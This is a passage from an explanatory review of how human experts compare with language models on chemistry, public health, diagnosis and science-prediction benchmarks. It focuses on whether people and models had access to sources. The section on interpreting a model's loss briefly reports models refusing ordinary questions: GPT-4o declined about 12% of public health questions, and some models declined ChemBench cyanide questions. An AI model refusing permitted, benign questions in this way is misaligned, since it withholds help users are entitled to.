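*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests of this kind for measuring what a model already knows and ignoring what it could find out. In its own test, AI agents had web access, scientific software and up to eight hours to rank real experiments by their outcome, but were not allowed to look up the results. The best agent averaged 0.478 on the public tasks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what random ranking would give. Predicting experiments is therefore still hard for models that can look up other information but not the results.

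### Questions chosen to be easy for people

The journal cases in SDBench are difficult for almost any doctor. In November 2026, by contrast, Google researchers built a test from questions that most people can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants.

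Four people answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without a search engine, calculator or language model. They needed no special training. They got 90.8% right, partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved. Before this selection and a further quality check, the score was 80.3% across all 315 candidate questions.

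The selection also worked against models, because a question was kept only if at least one model from a group available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Even so, 12 of the 18 models in the main results scored above 90.8% with one try at each question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 97.8%, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 68.7%. The models' scores include the variants, which the people never saw, but the variants were about as hard for models as the originals.

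Kelly and colleagues, who were mainly interested in reliability, also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 18.6%. These scores can't be compared with the human 90.8%, because each person answered each question once. If people made independent errors 9.2% of the time, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who has solved a puzzle can usually solve it again, but nobody has measured this.

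People and models also failed on different kinds of question. Before the selection, people did worst on the language, reasoning and arithmetic questions and best on the pictures, while models showed the opposite order. Across 19 narrower question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. On BrainBench, too, the difficulty of items for experts correlated only weakly with their difficulty for models, at 0.15 on average. An overall closed-book gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and a benchmark with more pictures or fewer logic puzzles could change which group scores higher.

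### What a score from memory is good for

A closed-book baseline measures recall and unaided reasoning well. It keeps people from finding a published answer, and it makes their score independent of the search engine they use. It may also be close to real working conditions for a doctor who must decide within a minute. But it leaves out too much for most professional work, because it does not measure how much an expert would gain from sources or colleagues, or whether the expert would know when to consult them.

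*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and matched each question to an expert in its subfield. The experts got about 20% right. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26% without web search. If the experts also worked without the web, specialists and models performed roughly equally well from memory.

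But the experts had a much better idea of which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they judged the outcome to be. Luo and colleagues had found that their models' confidence tracked accuracy, but they calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the text and did not ask the models to rate themselves.

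In practice, experts who doubt an answer can look it up or pass the question to someone else. Physicians tested on SDBench could do neither, so those who would have referred the patient still had to name a disease. The benchmark scored a wrong answer from them the same as a confident misdiagnosis.

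## People with sources against models without them

Other researchers have reversed the Microsoft study's setup, letting people look things up while most or all of the models answer from memory. A model that outscores people without using sources does so despite a disadvantage, though that disadvantage may also explain a lower score. The best-known example is ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, and a test of UK public health guidance used a similar setup.

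### Nineteen chemists and 236 questions

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, collected 2,788 chemistry questions from university exams, exercise sheets and chemical databases. They chose 236 of these for the comparison with people. They started with the questions labelled advanced, which might take an expert from several minutes to hours, and took at most three for each combination of topic and skill.

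Nineteen chemists answered ChemBench questions on a website. According to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, they were colleagues from the chemistry department, and the team built the site because the original files stored molecules as strings of characters that most chemists find hard to read. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 had a master's degree and were working on a PhD, two were past their first postdoctoral job, and one had a bachelor's degree.

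The researchers split the 236 questions into two parts. On one part, the chemists could use tools such as web search and ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but not language models or other people. On the other, they had no tools. The models had no outside help on either part, except for two agents that Körner mentions in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, the university's account of the study.

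OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, got almost twice as many questions right as the best chemist. Many other models beat the average chemist. Newer models have since replaced o1-preview, but the test may not separate them well. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison on the same 236 questions that found no difference between o1 and the smaller o3-mini.

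### Why the split gives no access gain

The difference between human scores on the open-book and closed-book parts would not measure the gain from access to sources, because the two parts contain different questions and nobody answered the same question both ways. The article's main text also gives no separate scores for the two parts, only the worst, average and best human scores over all the questions.

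Suppose the chemists had scored 45% with tools and 35% without. The tools would have added ten points if the questions in both parts were equally hard, nothing if the open-book questions were ten points easier, and twenty points if they were ten points harder.

The models' scores are weak evidence of whether the two parts were equally hard for the chemists. Most of the models had no tools on either part, so equal scores might mean that the parts were equally hard for models, but BrainBench and *Humanity's First Exam* both found that a question's difficulty for models is a poor guide to its difficulty for people. It would have been better to give half of the chemists tools on one part and the other half tools on the other.

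Judging roughly from the overall result, o1-preview very probably outscored the chemists even where they could look things up, unless it did much worse on those questions than on the rest. Suppose the two parts were the same size, o1-preview scored 60% on each, and the best chemist scored 30% overall. That chemist would have matched the model on the part with tools only by scoring zero on the part without them.

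The chemists also had an advantage unrelated to sources. Some questions asked how many signals a molecule would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on the molecule's symmetry. The chemists saw a drawing of the molecule, while the models had to work out its shape from a string of characters. On these questions, o1-preview got 22% right.

### Facts that were not in the papers

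Despite their lead, the models did poorly on questions that depended on specific facts, such as the official hazard statements for a chemical. The chemists looked up such facts in specialised databases, including PubChem, a large public collection of chemical data, and GESTIS, a German database of hazardous substances.

Mirza and colleagues also tested PaperQA2, an agent that searches the scientific literature, and it did not solve the problem. They explain that the facts are in databases and are hard to find in papers, which were PaperQA2's only outside source. In the accounting formula, f is close to zero for a fact that isn't in the collection, however good the search is. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same models access to the databases.

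Evidence from biology suggests that database access would help models less than one might hope. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) write that the database questions in their earlier benchmark were among the hardest partly because models then had little access to search. They wrote 86 new database questions and gave models web search and the ability to run code, but these questions were still among the hardest. A model has to navigate a specialised database, pick the right record from several with similar names and extract one precise value. In *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), four models averaged 3.13% on these questions by themselves and still only 27.60% when they worked through an agent system for biological data analysis.

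Körner quotes the group's leader, Kevin Jablonka, as saying that the two agents with tools "could not keep up with the best models". But an agent built on a weaker model can gain a lot from its tools and still finish behind a stronger model, so measuring what tools add means comparing an agent with its own underlying model. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) found that an agent with chemistry tools did not consistently beat the same models without them. Its error analysis suggests that specialised tools help with tasks such as predicting a synthesis, while exam-style questions depend more on reasoning correctly with what the model already knows.

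### The exam on which chemists scored 3%

ChemBench includes a sample of questions from a German certification exam on the law restricting the sale of dangerous chemicals. GPT-4 got 71% of them right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%.

A score of 3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The marking probably explains part of the gap, because ChemBench gives no credit for partly correct answers. If the questions have five options and any number of them can be right, a random guess succeeds one time in 32, or about 3%, and the chemists did no better than chance.

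It would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 understood chemical safety and that the chemists didn't. The exam tests legal rules and hazard classifications, which people learn when they need the certificate. A doctoral student who makes polymers has no particular reason to know them. The chemists were specialists for some of the 236 questions, but for these they were at best generalists, and a fair human score would have come from people who had passed the exam or were about to take it. (Matching people to questions is a general rule of baseline design.)

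Mirza and colleagues also found that, despite the pass marks, models did badly on toxicity and safety questions as a whole. In one group of questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 answered one correctly and six incorrectly. It rated its confidence at 1 out of 5 for the correct answer and at an average of 4 for the incorrect ones.

The people were better matched to the questions in a newer chemistry test from Peking University, which used 500 questions from the scientific literature and non-public exams. Second-year chemistry majors scored 40.3%, about the same as GPT-5, which scored 38.5% closed-book at its high reasoning setting, even though GPT-5 is a later and stronger model than o1-preview. A lead of almost two to one on ChemBench therefore doesn't reliably show how models compare with chemists on other questions.

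### Two minutes with a search engine

The UK Health Security Agency, which issues much of the country's public health guidance, wanted to know whether people who ask a chatbot about that guidance are worse off than people who search for it. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 687 government documents into PubHealthBench, a benchmark of more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions with seven options each. They tested 24 models, all without search or documents, partly because this matches the riskiest way to deploy a chatbot.

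For the human baseline, five people answered 600 questions between them. They could use any guidance they found online, but no AI tools. They were advised to spend no more than two minutes per question on average and to give their best guess when unsure. They got 88% right. The highest achievable score is about 97%, because roughly one question in twenty was faulty, usually with a second option as good as the official answer.

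The table gives some of the models' scores on 760 questions that experts reviewed. In the free-form version, models answered the same questions without answer options, and another model checked each answer against the guidance.

| | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, leaving out refusals | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 71% |
| o1 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 74% |
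| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.4% | 88.5% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 92.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 91.8% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 19% |
| People with search | 88% | | not tested |

With 600 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, not counting the added uncertainty from having only five participants. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore tied with the human participants, and the top three models scored four or five points higher.

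Harris and colleagues describe the 88% as simulating a member of the public who looks for guidance fairly quickly, but it may overstate how well such a person would do. The five participants were not trained public health specialists, but they worked for the agency and had relevant experience in data science or public health, so they probably knew its website better than most people. They also chose from seven possible answers, which a member of the public looking for guidance would not have.

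The 88% figure is probably too low as a baseline for specialists. A specialist in infectious disease would already know some of the answers, and would know which document to open for many of the others. Given more than two minutes, a specialist might well get close to 97% and beat every model in the table. Harris and colleagues didn't test any specialists, so a health agency can't use their result to judge whether a model could replace its own advisers.

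All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have little room to pull further ahead on PubHealthBench because GPT-4.5 is already about four points from the maximum. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on a suite of medical benchmarks. Their average score on PubHealthBench was 83.1%, the highest on any of the suite's tests with automatically checkable answers, even though some of the models were very small.

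### What a model's win shows

When a model without sources beats people who have them, it would normally beat the same people by more if they worked from memory. The exception is when searching lowers people's scores, as it did in the dental experiment. Such a win is therefore good evidence that the model has strong parametric knowledge on those questions, at least compared with those people.

The format matters, though, because a multiple-choice question lets a model pick an answer that it couldn't have produced. GPT-4.5 scored 34 points lower without the options, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 62 points lower. Strict grading explains some of the drop, since an answer could fail for adding advice that wasn't in the guidance, but Harris and colleagues found that the main problems were answers that left out or contradicted parts of the guidance.

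People would also lose points without the options, though possibly fewer than the models. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) cites research on other questions in which removing the options lowered accuracy by 39.4% for models and 22.3% for people. A drop of that size would take the human score from 88% to 66% if the figure means percentage points, or to 68% if it means a share of the original score. Either result would put people behind o1 and GPT-4.1 but ahead of GPT-4.5, which had beaten them on multiple choice. This is only a guess, but it makes the multiple-choice ranking an unreliable basis for choosing between a chatbot and a search engine.

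Models that win from memory can also lose their advantage when guidance changes. The questions cover guidance as of January 2025, and 31% of them came from documents that the government had at least partly updated during 2024. The models did well anyway, perhaps because many updates were minor. But if the government changed its vaccination schedule tomorrow, someone with a search engine could find the new one, while a model working from memory would still give the old one.

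### What a model's loss shows

A model's loss is harder to interpret, because refusals can lower its score. GPT-4o finished seven points behind the people on PubHealthBench, but it refused to answer about 12% of the questions and got 91.8% of the rest right. Much of its deficit came from these refusals rather than from gaps in its knowledge, though the refused questions may have been harder, so it might have scored below 91.8% if it had answered them all. Mirza and colleagues also report refusals on ChemBench, for example on questions about cyanides.

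Where a model does lack the knowledge, the formula gives an idea of how much sources would have to add. GPT-4o mini scored 83.5% on the full set of questions, 4.5 points below the people. If sources never misled it, it would match them by finding and correctly reading the right passage for 27% of the questions it had missed. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model that scored 47.6%, would need to do so for 77% of them. Lack of access to sources could easily explain GPT-4o mini's lower score, but Gemma 3 1B would also need to be good at reading to catch up.

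Feldman and colleagues, from the same team, later added the missing condition by letting models search the guidance from which the questions came. The best search method put the right passage among its first ten results for 99% of questions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose substantially, and smaller open-weight models with the passages matched or beat larger models without them. So for at least some of the models that had looked worse, the earlier scores mostly reflected recall and poorly predicted how well they would do with access to the guidance.

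The comparison with the five people is still unequal, because the models searched 5,358 passages that were certain to include the answer, while the people had to find it on the open web in a couple of minutes.

Researchers also cannot correct for missing access by adding the same number of points to every model. *Crucible* (2026) reran 14 models on 1,078 chemistry research tasks with their software tools switched off. Every model scored substantially lower, and the scores moved closer together because the models that did best with tools generally gained the most from them. Sources narrowed the gap in the invented example at the start because they filled in missing facts, but tools that take skill to use can widen it.

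People sometimes stay ahead when both sides have the same access. *MolDesignBench* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) asked models to design molecules to fit a written brief, using 17 chemistry tools. On the tasks that called for a new molecule, the tools cut GPT-5.4's failure rate on requirements about whether a molecule can enter the brain from 89% to 2%. But its failure rate on one measure of how well a molecule dissolves in fat barely changed, at 29% without tools and 30% with them.

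Three chemistry researchers then did 40 of the tasks under the same conditions as the models. They succeeded on 65% of the tasks that called for a new molecule and 75% of those that called for an improved version of an existing one, compared with 30% and 40% for GPT-5.4. There were only 20 tasks of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some requirements were only implied in the briefs, and a few briefs called for molecules that couldn't exist. Across the whole benchmark, the models had the most trouble with these two problems. The chemists also missed some of the implied requirements, but they still outscored GPT-5.4 by a wide margin and used the tools less often.

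## The same people tested before and after they receive sources

In the older search experiments, each person answered the same questions from memory and then with sources. This before-and-after design shows how much people gain from the sources, which ChemBench could not show for its chemists and their tools. In 2025, a team at Google used the design to compare physicians with a language model.

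### Twenty physicians and 302 cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 cases published between 2013 and 2023 in the journal series behind SDBench. Twenty American internal medicine physicians, with a median of nine years' experience, took part. Unlike the physicians on SDBench, who had to ask for findings one at a time, they received the full description of the patient at admission.

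For each case, a physician first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without books or internet access, and then revised the list with help. In the search arm, physicians could use search engines and other standard medical resources. In the other arm, they could also use AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnosis, and they hardly used the other resources. The researchers paired physicians of similar experience, gave each pair about 30 cases, and chose at random which of the two would work with AMIE on each case. AMIE also produced its own list of ten diagnoses for every case, without search.

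Specialists who had read the full published case then checked each list without knowing what help the physician had used. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list is correct. Top-10 accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first ten.

| | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians from memory, both arms | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians after search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
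| Physicians after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

### Counting the cases gained and lost

The 33.6% in the first row is an average over both arms, and the search arm happened to start higher. The 10.8-point difference between the first and second rows therefore overstates how much search improved top-10 accuracy. McDuff and colleagues also report how many cases each arm gained and lost. A case was gained if the correct diagnosis was on the physician's list only after they had help, and lost if it was on the first list but not the second. Each arm's starting score can be calculated from these counts and its final percentage.

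| | Search arm | AMIE arm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed from memory | 109 cases (36.1%) | 94 cases (31.1%) |
| Gained | 37 | 73 |
| Lost | 12 | 11 |
| Correct diagnosis listed with help | 134 cases (44.4%) | 156 cases (51.7%) |
| Access gain | 8.3 points | 20.5 points |

Search added a net 25 cases out of 302, or 8.3 points. Using the pooled baseline overstates this gain by almost a third and understates the gain from AMIE, giving 18.1 points instead of 20.5. The two starting scores average 33.6%, which matches the pooled baseline.

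The difference in starting scores also affects the comparison between AMIE and search as aids. Physicians finished 7.3 points higher with AMIE than with search, but they improved by 12.2 points more with AMIE. Both figures estimate the same effect. They differ because physicians scored lower from memory before using AMIE than before using search, probably by chance.

Physicians in the search arm lost 11% of their correct answers and corrected 19% of their wrong ones. Both rates are lower than in any of the four older search experiments. The answer format probably explains much of the difference. Physicians who can list ten diagnoses can add a new one without dropping an old one, so correct answers are easier to keep. Wrong answers are harder to correct because an undiagnosed illness could be any of hundreds of diseases, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one other answer.

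Some of the gain may come from longer lists, since each extra entry is another chance to include the correct diagnosis. The average list had 6.4 diagnoses from memory, 6.9 after search and 7.6 after AMIE.

### How much of the gap remained

Physicians in the search arm trailed AMIE by 23.0 points on top-10 accuracy before searching and by 14.7 points afterwards, so search closed a little over a third of the gap.

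On top-1 accuracy, the search arm finished only 4.9 points behind the model, at 24.3% against 29.2%. With about 300 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. The top-1 gap from memory was 13.3 points, but that figure uses the pooled baseline. If the search arm also started ahead on this measure, search added less than the 8.4 points calculated from the table.

The two measures differ because AMIE was better at listing the correct disease than at ranking it first. When the correct diagnosis was on its list, AMIE ranked it first about 49% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians after search. AMIE's score stayed at about 59% when McDuff and colleagues cut each of its lists to the length of the physician's, so its advantage didn't come from always listing ten diagnoses.

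A physician deciding what to test for benefits from a list that contains the right disease, even in fifth place. But SDBench accepts only one final diagnosis, so the top-1 result better indicates how much its ban on sources lowered the physicians' scores. Adding 8 points to their 19.9% would give about 28%, far below the generous estimate of 51% based on the older search experiments. Microsoft's system scored 83.9% on the same cases. The comparison is still rough, since SDBench also tests whether a doctor asks for the right information.

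Physicians in the AMIE arm did not make full use of AMIE's suggestions. The interface suggested that they begin by asking AMIE for its ten most likely diagnoses. Copying that list would have scored about 59%, but the physicians scored 51.7%. In interviews, some described discarding suggestions they thought were wrong or irrelevant, and a few of the discarded suggestions must have been correct.

### Could the physicians have done better with sources?

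The physicians spent an average of 7.2 minutes on the search stage. They used UpToDate in 34% of cases, Google in 30% and PubMed in 22%. The companies that recruited them paid market rates, with no bonus for accuracy. The 44.4% score reflects a fairly quick search, since a doctor with a seriously ill patient might read for an entire evening. The main problem physicians described was difficulty searching when they didn't know how to start or narrow a query, which can happen when the symptoms fit many diseases. More time wouldn't necessarily solve this problem.

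The design may also have held the physicians back. McDuff and colleagues say that they tended to stick to their first list, and that asking for a list before any search may have made this worse. Physicians who could search from the start might have scored higher. The best way to check would be to add a group that skips the closed-book round.

Other features of the design could have inflated the gain. No group revised its lists without help, so physicians may have gained some of the 37 cases by rereading them. A physician could also have found one of the published cases while searching, but this can't have happened often, because 81% of the wrong lists still lacked the correct diagnosis after the search.

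A bigger limitation is that the physicians were all generalists. Top-10 accuracy went from 34.6% from memory to 47.8% after search on the 159 internal medicine cases, from 22.7% to 33.3% on the 33 paediatric cases, and from 31.7% to 36.6% on the 42 neurology cases. The smaller increase in neurology would fit the idea that people search better in their own field, but the increase in paediatrics was nearly as large as in internal medicine. The evidence is weak either way, because the from-memory scores pool both arms and the groups outside internal medicine are small.

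Specialists took part only as graders who already knew the diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* comes closer to a comparison with specialists who have sources. It describes Dr. CaBot, a system in which a model such as OpenAI's o3 searches about 1.6 million abstracts from clinical journals and writes a discussion of the case. Internists, who didn't know which was which, compared these discussions with those of the experts who had presented the same cases in the journal. On 22 cases, they rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how well they would engage learners. But internists are generalists, and they can be impressed by a discussion that doesn't name the right disease.

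### Newer models on the same cases

AMIE is now an old model, built on Google's PaLM 2 from 2023. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the same series, published between 2021 and September 2024. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. The cases and graders differ from McDuff's, but a top-1 score of 52% is more than double what the physicians reached with search. The near tie between AMIE and the physicians on this measure is therefore weak evidence about later models, and o1-preview has since been replaced several times.

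Brodeur and colleagues also checked whether o1-preview had memorised the published cases. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Neither AMIE nor o1-preview could search, but CaBot's results give some idea of what search adds on this kind of material. CaBot scored 81% on text questions based on the journal's cases, and o3 without search scored 76%. Search may not explain the whole difference, because CaBot also saw two similar cases as examples. The gain was much larger on questions that required the exact article behind a medical claim, where CaBot included the right article among its ten suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 alone.

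### Scientists given background facts

In April 2026, Sehwag and colleagues used the same two-round design to test scientists and models on SciPredict's 405 questions, all about experiments published after March 2025. The scientists answered the questions first without and then with a few background facts, which other experts had selected, mostly from earlier research. The models also answered with and without these facts.

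The researchers also ran a third version for the models, in which they quizzed each model on the background facts and then supplied only the ones it got wrong.

| | No background | Full background | Only facts new to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 20.3% | 21.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 26.9% | 23.2% |
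| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 19.5% |

The experts' score rose by less than one point, from 82 correct answers to 85, with one more each in physics, chemistry and biology. The models gained about three points on average, so their lead grew slightly. Gemini 3 Pro went from 5.0 to 6.3 points ahead of the experts, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.8 to 6.3. With 405 questions, chance could explain much of these leads.

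Being given background is very different from searching for it. A person who searches has to work out what they don't know, find it and decide whether to trust it. On SciPredict, someone who had read the published experiment had already chosen the relevant facts, so test-takers didn't have to find them. This resembles an oracle condition, except that the background wasn't supposed to contain the answer. Sehwag and colleagues turned search off for the models because a scientist or model with open web search might have found the paper and looked up the result.

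The background also varied in usefulness. One question was what happens to a beam of cold rubidium atoms when researchers increase the power of the laser trap. The two background facts describe advantages of this type of beam but don't mention the effect of more power. Another question was how two kinds of capuchin monkey compare in social tolerance and problem-solving. Its background describes the brown capuchins and their relatives as tool users that tolerate company, which nearly gives away the answer.

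The last column of the table shows that all four models did worse when the facts they already had were removed from the background, and two scored lower than with no background at all. This is surprising because removing those facts should have made no difference if background helped only by filling gaps in a model's knowledge. The scores in that column seem to come from single runs, so the small differences are unreliable, but the pattern held for nearly all the models tested. Pointing out which of its facts are relevant seems to help a model use them. The accounting formula has no term for this effect, since it treats knowledge as something a model either has or lacks.

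Models were worse at choosing the relevant facts for themselves. When they wrote their own background before answering, accuracy usually fell, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 22.6% to 19.2%. A model that can't tell which facts matter may also search for the wrong things, though SciPredict did not test this.

The experts may have gained less than the models because they had already committed to an answer and a written explanation, rather than because they were worse at using background. Each model started afresh in every condition. In one published example, a physicist gave the same value, 0.4, in both rounds and explained it in almost the same words. That value was within the accepted range, so there was no reason to change it, but an expert with a wrong answer might be just as reluctant to revise it.

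The same example raises doubts about whether the first round was closed-book. The physicist's first explanation cites two papers by author and year, and the second also cites specific figures in them by number. The description of the human baseline mentions no ban on looking things up. If experts consulted papers in the first round, the 0.7 points measure what a few selected facts add to an expert's own research, which could well be very little.

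It would also help to know how many answers changed in each direction. A net gain of three correct answers could mean that the experts changed very few answers, or that they corrected 20 wrong answers and changed 17 correct ones to wrong ones.

### Physicians who had sources from the start

Some well-known comparisons gave physicians sources but had no closed-book round. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) gave 50 physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six diagnostic cases. All of them could consult their usual sources, such as UpToDate and Google. Half could also use GPT-4, and the rest could not use any language model.

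The physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored every part, and the final diagnosis counted for only a small share of the points. The physicians' median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% with conventional resources plus GPT-4. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

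The cases had never been public, so neither the physicians nor GPT-4 could have found the answers in print, which makes this a cleaner open-book test than one based on published cases. But the 74% combines what the physicians knew with what they looked up, and the trial can't separate the two. The resources would have added only 2 points if physicians could have scored 72% from memory, but 14 points if they could have scored 60%.

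The gap between GPT-4 and the physicians with conventional resources was 16 points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide because GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each. Some of the gap may reflect writing speed. The physicians took about nine minutes per case, and a model can write out every finding for and against three diagnoses in seconds.

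Access to GPT-4 raised the score of Goh's physicians by only 2 points, while access to AMIE raised top-10 accuracy by 20.5 points in McDuff's experiment. Goh's physicians had less room to improve and had to write their own prompts, whereas McDuff's had a suggested first question. The two experiments also used completely different scoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that Goh's trial never tested the explanations proposed for its result, such as poor prompting or attachment to a first impression, and that its confidence interval, from −4 to 8 points, allows for a modest benefit.

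A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases about how to treat or manage a patient. Again, half had only conventional resources and half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

Brodeur and colleagues later reused the cases and physician scores from both trials to test o1-preview. They also compared o1 with two senior physicians on 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. They describe the results as superhuman, but the physicians' access to sources varied between the tests.

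| Test | Sources the physicians had | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases | UpToDate, Google and similar | 74% | 97% (o1-preview) |
| Five management cases | UpToDate, Google and similar | 34% | 86% (o1-preview) |
| Emergency patients, at triage | Patient's record only | 54% and 48% | 66% (o1) |
| Emergency patients, on admission | Patient's record only | 76% and 68% | 80% (o1) |
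| 143 published journal cases | No physicians tested | – | 78% (o1-preview) |

In the first two rows, o1-preview led even though the physicians had sources and it did not. On the diagnostic cases, its lead was about 20 points after adjustment, but the confidence interval just included zero because o1-preview answered each of the six cases only once.

The lead on the management cases is much larger, at 49 points after adjustment. o1-preview more than doubled the 42% that GPT-4 alone had scored on the same cases. The grading may have contributed to the lead. Earlier graders had scored the physicians' answers, so the physicians who graded o1-preview did not compare the two sets of answers blind. Even so, a difference in strictness would have to be enormous to explain all 49 points.

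The emergency comparison had better grading because the graders saw all the lists in the same format and could rarely tell which came from a model. But it was effectively closed-book, because the two physicians worked only from the patient's record, which describes the patient but not the diseases that could cause the symptoms.

The gap there also shrank as the record grew. At triage, when the record held little more than a nurse's note and some vital signs, o1 was 11 points ahead of the better physician. By the time the patient reached a ward or intensive care, the record included test results and other doctors' assessments, and the lead had fallen to 4 points, or three of the 79 patients.

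## Conservation specialists and ten models on one evidence database

Whereas the before-and-after studies mostly varied what people could look up, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, varied what models could look up. They gave ten models questions about wildlife conservation, both without sources and with various documents, and compared them with specialists who could use an evidence database throughout. Without sources, the models did much worse than the specialists, but most did about as well once they received pages from a good search of the same database.

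### The database and its questions

Conservationists sometimes spend heavily on measures that don't work. In *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions*, Grimwood and Christie give the example of bat gantries, structures over major British roads that are meant to help bats avoid traffic, which have cost at least £1 million and are largely ineffective. The University of Cambridge's Conservation Evidence database collects studies of conservation measures, which it calls actions. At the time of the experiment it held more than 8,800 studies and listed 3,890 actions, 2,250 of which had been tested in at least one study. Each action has its own page, with a few key messages summarising the findings. The pages fall into 26 topic areas, such as bees, peatland and amphibians.

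Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three or four multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about each of the 2,250 actions from their key messages. (Claude wrote them alone, although Grimwood and Christie credit all ten models.) Software then discarded questions that would make no sense without the page and questions that asked only for the database's own rating of an action. It also measured how similar the options were to each other and to the question, by dividing the number of words two texts shared by the number of different words in the two combined. Two options that were too similar might both be correct, and a correct option that was too similar to the question would be easy to identify from the wording alone.

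This left 1,867 questions. Iyer and colleagues call them unfiltered because no person had checked them, so some probably have a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

For the comparison with people, the researchers drew three actions at random from each topic area and applied the same software filters, repeating this until every area had at least one question. Two members of the Conservation Evidence team then independently rejected questions that were unclear, had inaccurate answers or had more than one defensible answer. They discussed their disagreements and checked the remaining 45 questions again.

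Six other members of the team answered all 45 questions in an online survey between August and October 2024. They help curate the database and regularly use it to answer questions from practitioners. For each question, they chose an option and linked to the page they had used, so the survey measured both whether they answered correctly and whether they found the right source.

### Six conditions for the models

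In the closed-book condition, a model received only the question and its answer options. In the oracle condition, it also received the page Claude had used to write the question. A third condition provided that page plus a random one from the same topic area, to test whether irrelevant text would distract the model.

In the other three conditions, software searched the database and passed two pages to the model. Keyword search ranks pages by how often the question's words appear in them, adjusted for page length. It can miss a page that describes the same thing in different words. Meaning-based search uses a small language model to turn every page and question into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Hybrid search takes the top five pages from each method, then another small model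 compares each page with the question and keeps the best two.

The table gives the results for three of the models on the 1,867 questions.

| Condition | Right page supplied | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | never | 69.8% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| Keyword search | 61.8% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |
| Meaning-based search | 75.2% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 77.8% |
| Hybrid search | 83.2% | 90.2% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
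| Right page and a distracting page | always | 94.4% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Oracle | always | 95.3% | 93.4% | 90.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest score of the ten models in every condition, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, had the lowest. Hybrid search raised each model's score 17 to 23 points above its closed-book score. Even a perfect search would have supplied one irrelevant page along with the right one, so the condition with a distracting page is a more realistic upper limit for these searches than the oracle condition.

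Some of the hybrid search's advantage may come from the extra model that picks the final two pages, rather than from combining two kinds of search. Iyer and colleagues did not add this step to keyword search or meaning-based search alone, so their results can't separate the two effects. When meaning-based search missed the right page, it often came close. It found at least one page from the right topic area for 85.8% of questions, compared with 62.7% for keyword search.

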